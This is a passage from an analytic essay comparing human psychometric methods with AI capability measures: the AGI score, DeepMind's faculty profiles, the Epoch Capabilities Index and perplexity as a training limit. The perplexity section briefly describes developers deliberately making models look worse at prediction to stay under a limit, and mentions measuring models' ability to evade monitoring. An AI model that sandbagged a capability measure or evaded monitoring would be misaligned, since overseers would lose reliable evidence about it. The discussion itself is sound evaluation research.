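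Human test scores also contain more measurement error than benchmark scores, because people get tired and distracted, and take short tests. This widens the gap between Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 for language models and the 0.45 to 0.50 found in people. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of a typical human subtest (the share of the variance in scores that isn't random error) at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and that of their benchmarks at 0.97. Correcting for this raises the human average to about 0.6 and the language model average to 0.75, so error accounts for nearly half of the gap. The narrow range of the benchmarks, which were all verbal or mathematical, probably accounts for some of the rest. Wechsler's verbal subtests correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60 even before correction.

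Researchers can experiment on language models in ways they never could on people, and this is the most useful difference between the two. Gignac and Szodorai suggest varying a system's processing speed and efficiency and observing the effect on the correlations. Developers could also train many small models from scratch, assigning the amount of compute and the mixture of subjects at random. Compute would then be unrelated to date, developer or choice of data. Researchers could hold compute exactly constant and see whether training in one subject still improved performance in the others.

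## Human ability batteries applied to machines

Factor studies look for dimensions in scores on existing benchmarks. Researchers can also start with a list of human abilities and test a single AI system on each one. *A Definition of AGI* did this in October 2025 with abilities from CHC theory, psychologists' standard classification, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026. Neither needs a population of models, so both avoid the sampling problems of factor studies. But both assume that a task which isolates an ability in people also isolates it in a machine, which is probably false for some tasks.

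### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten components, each worth 10 percentage points.

| Component | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
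| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Recalling and updating lists, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a conversation from an earlier day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
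| Speed | Reading, writing, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

One of Hendrycks's co-authors is Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician who combined Carroll's model of abilities with Cattell and Horn's. To arrive at ten components, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped smell, touch and bodily movement, merged general with specialist knowledge and processing speed with reaction time, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. If storage and retrieval counted as one component out of nine, GPT-5 would score 61%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's work and describes the ten components as what remains after removing six physical or sensory ones, which leaves out the merging and splitting.

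Many of the tests have a pass mark. A model earns one point for science if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it is proficient in at least two. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take after a university-level course at school, is enough to show proficiency in chemistry or biology, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers. Scoring above the pass mark earns no extra credit, so a model that could do original research in mathematics would get the same 10 points as one that had only mastered calculus. This makes the score a better measure of breadth than an ordinary average, in which a very high result in one area can mask failure in another.

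Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the approach with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop one that a favoured system does badly on. But the audit also finds the definition unclear about whether doing the tasks when prompted is enough.

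The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a model from 2025, so it can't be used to estimate what current models would score.

### Equal weights in place of *g*

The AGI score replaces the general factor at the top of Carroll's hierarchy with a simple sum. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

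For people, the choice of weights would hardly matter. Suppose ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, roughly the usual figure, and one psychologist weights them equally while another gives five of them double weight. The two totals will correlate at 0.995, because people who are good at those five are usually good at the others. The weights can matter much more for a single AI system with a very uneven profile. Doubling the weight of GPT-5's five best components raises its score to 66%, and doubling the weight of its five worst lowers it to 48%.

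*A Definition of AGI* brings in *g* as an analogy. Citing Jensen, it compares a mind to an engine and overall intelligence to horsepower, and argues that the weakest components limit the whole. But its total is the sum of ten scores, so a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, even though the paper itself warns that such a system would have a form of amnesia. Multiplying the scores would penalize weaknesses too heavily, since GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, though people have mostly remembered the totals.

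### Memory, notebooks and other workarounds

The zeros for memory storage depend on what counts as part of the system. The test tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and applying a format the user explained earlier in the week. A developer can get a model to do this by giving it a very long record of past conversations or letting it search a database of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long records are expensive, overload the model's attention and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

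If that is right, a test lasting several weeks would expose the weakness even without a rule against workarounds. If a system with a notebook passed, it would be hard to argue that it could not remember. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses its skill with text to make up for what it can't work out in a single step, yet GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that allowed this.

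One form of the complaint that the score is human-centred concerns AI systems made of several programs. A person's memory is in one head, but such a system might do everything a person can even though none of its programs is general. A definition that tests each program for human-like abilities could wrongly reject the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they set out to define human-level AI, and they acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. Their reply is fair if the score is a checklist of things people can do, but poor if a low score is supposed to show that a system lacks generality.

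### DeepMind's profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out DeepMind's alternative. Ryan Burnell had also led the first factor study of language models, and Shane Legg is a co-author. They propose ten faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing what one knows and noticing one's own errors)
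- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response
- problem solving
- social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight. The list comes from experimental psychology and neuroscience more than from correlations between test scores, which is why it has separate entries for attention and metacognition but not for mathematics or reading.

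In the evaluation, researchers first test the AI system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, using private questions and an independent auditor. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile, without combining them into a total score.

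The paper never uses the term "IQ", and "general factor" appears only in the title of a cited work on process overlap theory. Burnell had worked with one of that theory's inventors on the 2023 factor study, so this can't be due to ignorance of *g*. The omission fits the avoidance claim, but it also fits the paper's design, because a factor that summarises differences among many systems isn't useful for profiling one.

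The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and DeepMind has not yet published one of a real system. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are inadequate, particularly for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for those five abilities.

DeepMind takes nearly the opposite view to *A Definition of AGI* on workarounds. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest and because people will use the whole system. The same product, with the same database of notes, could therefore fail on long-term memory under *A Definition of AGI* and pass under DeepMind's framework. Burnell and colleagues admit that testing the whole system creates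 problems. For example, a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with people. The criticism is fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose pass marks to represent a well-educated adult but did not give the whole battery to a sample of such adults. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or higher among exam takers, who are already a selected group. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which is much more than having a degree.

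DeepMind would compare AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. It reasons that many real-world tasks need knowledge that people normally acquire by adulthood and through schooling. The education requirement makes the standard harder to meet. If a system scored at the median for all adults and the requirement removed the lowest-scoring fifth, the system would beat only 30 of every 80 people left, and its percentile would drop from 50 to about 38.

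Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten would match the abilities of at least half the sample. It would do so on each faculty taken separately, but its combination of abilities would be quite rare. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would be better all round than almost any human who has ever lived.

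### Neuropsychological tests

Haznitrama and colleagues went further than either framework in actually testing systems. Alongside their factor analysis, they adapted three tests that psychologists use to study specific abilities, often in patients, and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

- **Raven's matrices.** These pattern puzzles came in the usual picture format and in a version made of letters and symbols.
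- **Spatial working memory.** The test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses marks for reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
- **Wisconsin card sorting.** The test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number, and has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After five correct matches in a row the rule changes without warning.

The best models equalled or exceeded the human range on all three tests when the tests were given as text. They did much worse with pictures, and some were erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the easier picture version of the box task, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs.

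The human comparison was small, with eleven people doing the box and card tasks and nine doing the text version of Raven's matrices. On the box task, people scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble holding information in mind, while models have trouble manipulating information they already have.

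I doubt the second half of that conclusion. When the researchers added a text description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. If GPT-5 could not manipulate the information, it should have kept failing. It seems more likely that it had misread the pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues do separate reading errors, such as naming a box that doesn't exist, from tracking errors, such as reopening an empty one, but a model that misreads a picture may well reopen an empty box too.

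The results for Raven's matrices raise a similar doubt. People averaged 0.81 on the picture version in an earlier study but only about 0.44 on the text version, while models generally did better on text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning, because fluid reasoning by definition doesn't depend on format. If so, one format must add a difficulty for people that it doesn't add for models, or the reverse. Whether a model appears to reason better than a person then depends on the format the researcher uses.

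### Measurement invariance between people and machines

Psychologists would ask whether these tests have measurement invariance between people and models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition, in which X is the test score, ξ is the ability and F is the distribution of scores:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

Once we know a test-taker's ability, learning their group should not change the score we expect. In the simplest model, each score is X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is ability, λ is the loading, α is the expected score when ability is zero, and ε is noise. If λ differs between two groups, the same improvement in ability raises their scores by different amounts. If only α differs, one group is expected to score higher than the other at every level of ability.

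Digit span is a good example. An examiner reads out a list of digits, and the person repeats it from memory. The score depends on memory because the list is gone. A language model usually receives the list as text that stays in its context window, where the model can consult it while answering. It can copy the digits, so its score will be close to the maximum regardless of how much information it can hold in mind. In the equation, α is very high and λ is about zero.

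*Strong Memory, Weak Control* compares models with published human norms:

| | People | Most models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated forwards | 7 | More than 50 |
| Digits repeated backwards | 5 | 11 to 20 |

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) treats forward digit span as a test of short-term memory and backward digit span as a test of working memory, as psychologists do. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such tasks test access to the context window instead, because the model can look back at the digits. A proper test would require the model to remember information that appears nowhere in the text. For example, an examiner could ask a model to choose a number without writing it down and then ask questions about it.

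*CogBattery* (2026), which compared 54 models with people, avoids interpreting its digit span results as capacities for the same reason. The models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit lists forwards, compared with 33% for people, but only 61% of three-digit lists backwards, compared with 96% for people. Because the models had the digits in front of them, a lack of memory capacity can't explain their failures on the reversed lists.

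The *n*-back task has the same weakness. The test-taker sees a series of items and must respond whenever the current one matches the item *n* steps earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) called it arguably the gold standard for measuring human working memory and used it to look for a similar limit in ChatGPT. But *CogBattery* found that many models report matches too readily, with a false alarm rate on ordinary items about 26 percentage points above people's. They also barely distinguished true matches from lures, which are items that resemble matches. A low score might therefore reflect a tendency to answer "match" rather than a limited memory.

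Processing speed is even harder to compare. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) gave models parts of the Wechsler adult test but left out processing speed because there was no clear way to keep the conditions that make the human norms valid. DeepMind measures speed separately from its ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. *A Definition of AGI* makes speed 10% of its AGI score, so a company could raise a model's score by running it on faster chips.

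The CHC categories may not apply to machines. Ilić and Gignac could not fit benchmark scores to them, but this is only suggestive because they used ordinary benchmarks rather than tests built for the purpose. Nobody has shown that the ten components of the AGI score are separate abilities in machines.

### Does it matter how a machine does the task?

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind partly address these problems with a framework that covers what a system can accomplish, not how. If someone wants a system that can repeat fifty digits, it doesn't matter that it copies them. They note that the division into short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI, so they would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat the context window as a form of working memory.

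A model's score on a human ability test describes its performance on the tasks in that test. In people, a score on a digit span test, which involves repeating a list of digits, is useful because it predicts performance on other tasks, and that prediction depends on what produced the score. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the general point that several descriptions can fit the same test results but differ on everything else. For example, "has an excellent working memory" and "can copy text it can see" both fit a perfect digit span, but they predict different results on a task in which the model has to keep track of something it never wrote down.

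Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools that companies advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Evidence about how a system works, or how well it does on a test, doesn't automatically show how well it will do a job. Burnell and colleagues also accept this. They call for separate tests in real use and say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

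### The case for tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific ones. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may show a number, but if it shows zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population.
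2. The score can be interpreted as a trait only where the relation between the trait and the answers still holds.
3. AI systems do not belong to that population, and researchers have rarely checked whether the relation holds for them.
4. So a human-like score is not good evidence of a human-like trait.

In one study, GPT-4 completed a personality questionnaire 100 times. In people, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in their answers to it. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, so the share explained was about 6%.

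The comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loading describes differences among 470 people, while the model's loading describes random variation in its own answers. Testing one person 100 times might also give a low loading. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to exclude them. They acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable.

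Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews research in which models agreed with both statements and their opposites, and in which their answers did not form the five personality factors found in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined human tests of sexism, racism and morality and, according to Sühr and colleagues, rejected them because models' scores did not correspond to how the models behaved in related tasks.

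Most of this concerns questionnaires, on which a model can describe itself as inventive without being so. Ability tests are different because a model can't solve a new logic puzzle just by agreeing with everything. A correct answer to a new problem shows at least that the model can solve that problem. The Wisconsin card test also works better for machines than digit span does, because the model still has to infer the rule, which never appears in the record of past moves. Researchers therefore need to check human ability tests one at a time, since a blanket ban would exclude some good ones.

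The two camps are also closer than the slogan suggests. Olawale Salaudeen co-authored both *Position* and *A Definition of AGI*. Sühr and colleagues do not object to ranking models with benchmarks, and they want AI researchers to adopt psychologists' standards for building and checking tests. They also list problems their own proposal must solve, such as what would count as a representative sample of models and whether one model is an individual or a population.

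Tests made for AI would be very useful for comparing models with one another. But anyone using them to decide whether a system had reached human level would also have to give them to people and show that they measured the same thing in people and AI systems.

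## Single-number capability indices and what they keep from psychometrics

People who compare AI models usually want one number for each. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures "general capability" using a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. Artificial Analysis publishes a rival, the Intelligence Index, which relies less on psychometrics despite its name. It is a weighted average of scores on tests that the firm runs itself.

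### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Evaluators move on to harder benchmarks once the best models score near the maximum, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to compare such models. Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its researchers took part, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

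The method comes from item response theory, which gives the probability that a test-taker will answer an exam question correctly. Ho and colleagues put a whole benchmark in place of the question, and the percentage score in place of the probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
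- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

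Two models with no benchmark in common can be linked through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1, and benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 130.

1. Model X scores 73% on benchmark 1, which puts X 10 points above that difficulty, at 140.
2. X scores 27% on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 must be 10 points above X, at 150.
3. Model Y scores 73% on benchmark 2, which puts Y at 160.
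4. Y scores 50% on benchmark 3, so benchmark 3 is also at 160.
5. Model Z scores 27% on benchmark 3, which puts Z at 150.

Z is 10 points ahead of X, but the whole gap depends on Y. Suppose Y's developer had trained it specifically for benchmark 2, raising its score there from 50% to 73% without improving it at anything else. Then Y and benchmark 3 should both be at 150, and Z at 140, level with X.

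Real data contain many overlapping chains, which limits the error one specialised model can cause. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Many solutions fit equally well, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The current index combines 41 benchmarks and sets its scale by two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

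This is very close to Spearman's general factor. If we replace each score with log(score / (1 − score)), much as Kearns did, the formula becomes αC − αD. Capability is then the single factor, and a benchmark's slope serves as its loading. But Epoch AI's current method assumes the positive manifold, which Spearman had to discover. It allows only positive slopes, so it could never reveal a benchmark on which more capable models do worse.

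The index also assumes that one factor is enough. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity, but it works fairly well. Its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

### What a score means

The ECI has two anchor models and no reference population, so an ECI of 150, unlike an IQ of 150, doesn't measure how far a model is above average. Epoch AI calls a score by itself "an abstract number." The best way to interpret one is with the curves Epoch AI publishes, which convert a score into an expected result on each benchmark.

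*General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another way in which ECI resembles IQ. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130, and the distances between ECI scores likewise depend on modelling assumptions. Benchmark results may rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

Benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. If T = e^C, the formula T^α / (T^α + e^(αD)) predicts exactly the same scores as the original one and ranks the models in the same order. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved steadily on the C scale, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the T scale, the same improvement is exponential growth of 73% a year.

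This affects claims about the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A sudden change of speed would also appear on the T scale, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. A claim of gradual acceleration is less secure, because the same data could show steady progress on another equally good scale.

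The best evidence that the index captures something beyond its own benchmarks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to estimate how time horizons rise with capability, and the other 40% to check the result. The index's capability scores accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizons. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but with only about ten models.

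However, capability and time horizons have both risen with release date, so they would correlate anyway. A harder test would be to compare models released within the same few months and see whether those with a higher ECI also have longer time horizons.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the index's data, using principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component has all positive weights and explains about half the variance, which is close to the usual figure for people but much less than the 90% in Krakauer's data. The share is probably lower than Krakauer's partly because the benchmarks include games, video and computer-aided design as well as mathematics and programming. The true share may be even lower, because Epoch AI filled in each missing score from the five most similar models,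 which tends to make data look more regular than they are.

Parallel analysis gives borderline support for the second component. It has positive weights on tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The evidence for a separate dimension is thin, though, because five closely related models are nearer to one independent observation than to five.

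Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers from two groups have the same overall ability but different chances of answering a particular question correctly. They routinely check for it in human tests, where it can mean that a question is unfair. In AI it may only mean that a company has built a model that is good at programming. It would then be a mistake to delete the benchmark or to choose a programming assistant by its overall score. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, which partly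 solves the problem.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. This is largely the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, but developers' effort adds another reason for the correlations. Epoch AI accepts that benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, and treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

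Claudiness may be even weaker evidence against the deep world than "slight" suggests. Psychologists who believe in a common cause have always accepted narrower abilities as well, and a language model could have both. Claudiness counts only against an extreme version of the deep world, in which developers can do nothing except raise the one underlying ability. Epoch AI suggests a better test, checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark correlates with the first component. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual for it.

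Avoiding the word "intelligence" makes it easier to leave this question open, because "general capability" sounds more like a description than an inner quality. But Epoch AI itself explains a steep benchmark curve by saying that "a little extra intelligence goes a long way", which treats intelligence as a cause. People can make the same mistake with "capability" by saying that a model did well on a benchmark because its ECI is high, when the ECI is calculated from such results.

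A single dimension works even less well when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human baselines and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. No single difficulty value D can describe such a benchmark. The post therefore tries four dimensions of ability, and calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put people and AI systems on a single dimension.

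### Perplexity as a yardstick for limiting AI

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over a single number that might help decide when developers should stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs neither exam questions nor a group of models to compare. He argues that most AI methods merely harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict text.

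In this first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts real text. The model's loss on each token is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

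Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's main proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone. Pachocki thinks perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

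The word "intelligence" is used again here, along with a causal claim that better prediction is the main source of new abilities. Developers can test this claim by changing how well a model predicts and seeing what else changes. Correlations between benchmarks could not support it.

OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training. The same post mentions that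 the dataset is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, either of which might have distorted the curve.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets them out.

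The first is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise solving problems and writing code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3. Their capability scores are very different:

| Model | Anthropic's internal score | Ho and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 2.09 |
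| o1 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 149 | 2.51 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In the right-hand column, which comes from public benchmarks, the models are in the same order and almost identically spaced. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Anthropic's internal index is adapted from Epoch AI's and takes most of its models from the public data, though most of its benchmarks are private, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. But outsiders can use the public column to check Kaplan's main example without access to Anthropic's tests.

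Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the number look worse. Under a limit, a company would want its model to seem bad at prediction, the reverse of the usual worry that companies will inflate their scores. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that really occurs. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude and worry more about subtle versions. They still support the proposal but prefer other ways to slow AI down.

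Third, Kaplan thinks that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their models' log-perplexities are not directly comparable. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.51. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right,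 since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity. If a new model is more confident, its accuracy must also rise enough, or its perplexity will be higher. Suppose one model answers questions with two options, gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. Another gives its preferred answer 0.99 and is right 85% of the time, but its log-perplexity is 0.70 because each confident mistake adds a large loss. At that level of confidence, it would have to be right just over 89% of the time to have the lower log-perplexity.

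A psychometrician would want every company tested on the same text, divided in the same way, and would want that text to cover more than one company's code. They would also ask how well perplexity predicts the abilities that the limit is supposed to control. Kaplan's alternative partly addresses this. Alongside loss, he would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are much closer to the dangers in question than any general score.

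### Error, dimensions and outside tasks

The indices differ in how much they reveal about their own quality:

| Measure | Error | Number of dimensions | Evidence from outside tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 90% interval for each model | One assumed, with a possible second found separately | Predicts METR's time horizons |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Estimated from repeated runs | One total, with one dominant factor found by outside researchers | Zhu tested predictions of professional work |
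| AGI score | None given | Ten components, not tested as separate abilities | None given |
| Perplexity | Small test dataset | One by definition | Forecasts strength after pretraining but misses later gains |

An interval can leave out important kinds of error. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks or the use of a single dimension. Artificial Analysis estimated the margin of error for earlier versions of its index at less than one percentage point either way, but that covers only repeat runs of the same tests. Neither figure shows how much a model's score would change with different tests.

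Psychometricians would estimate the reliability of a single-number index by dividing its benchmarks into two random halves, calculating an index from each, and correlating the two across models. If the halves correlated at 0.9, the standard formula would give the full index a reliability of 2 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.95. Repeating this within groups of models released around the same time would show whether the index can distinguish models of the same generation, which is what most buyers need.

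Combining many benchmarks reduces error, as Kearns argues. A mislabelled answer in one mathematics test matters less if there are several other mathematics tests. But this works only if the errors are unrelated. If the errors on 41 benchmarks correlated at 0.2, perhaps because a developer had trained its models on many of the public questions, the error in a simple average would be three times as large as if they were unrelated, and adding more public benchmarks would hardly reduce it.

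Individual benchmarks are often worse than the indices built from them. Bean and colleagues (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 experts and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. *AI Measurement Science*, from a Stanford laboratory, argues more broadly that researchers often design benchmarks "without formal notions of validity, reliability, or calibration". An index can estimate how hard such a benchmark is, but it cannot show whether a benchmark called "reasoning" measures reasoning.

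*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used the first principal component of capability benchmarks as a general score and correlated it with results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The highly correlated benchmarks lack what psychometricians call discriminant validity, which means that a test of one thing should not mainly measure another. The component is used here only as a summary of benchmark results, so the analysis doesn't require deciding whether it is intelligence. A high correlation is still only a warning, because more capable models might really be safer in some respects.

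Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, base their scales on the content of questions instead of on correlations. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question needs, and used a language model to grade each question on all of them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This keeps the central idea of item response theory, but a question's difficulty does not depend on which models failed it, so adding or removing models does not move the scale. In tests on 15 language models, the scales helped to predict success on individual questions, including unfamiliar kinds.

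The rubrics also need checking. A psychometrician would check whether human experts give the same grades as the language model, and whether, for systems built in different ways, a question graded 4 for reasoning is harder than one graded 3. If the grades pass both checks, a user could estimate whether a model can do a new job by grading what the job demands, which a single index score does not allow.
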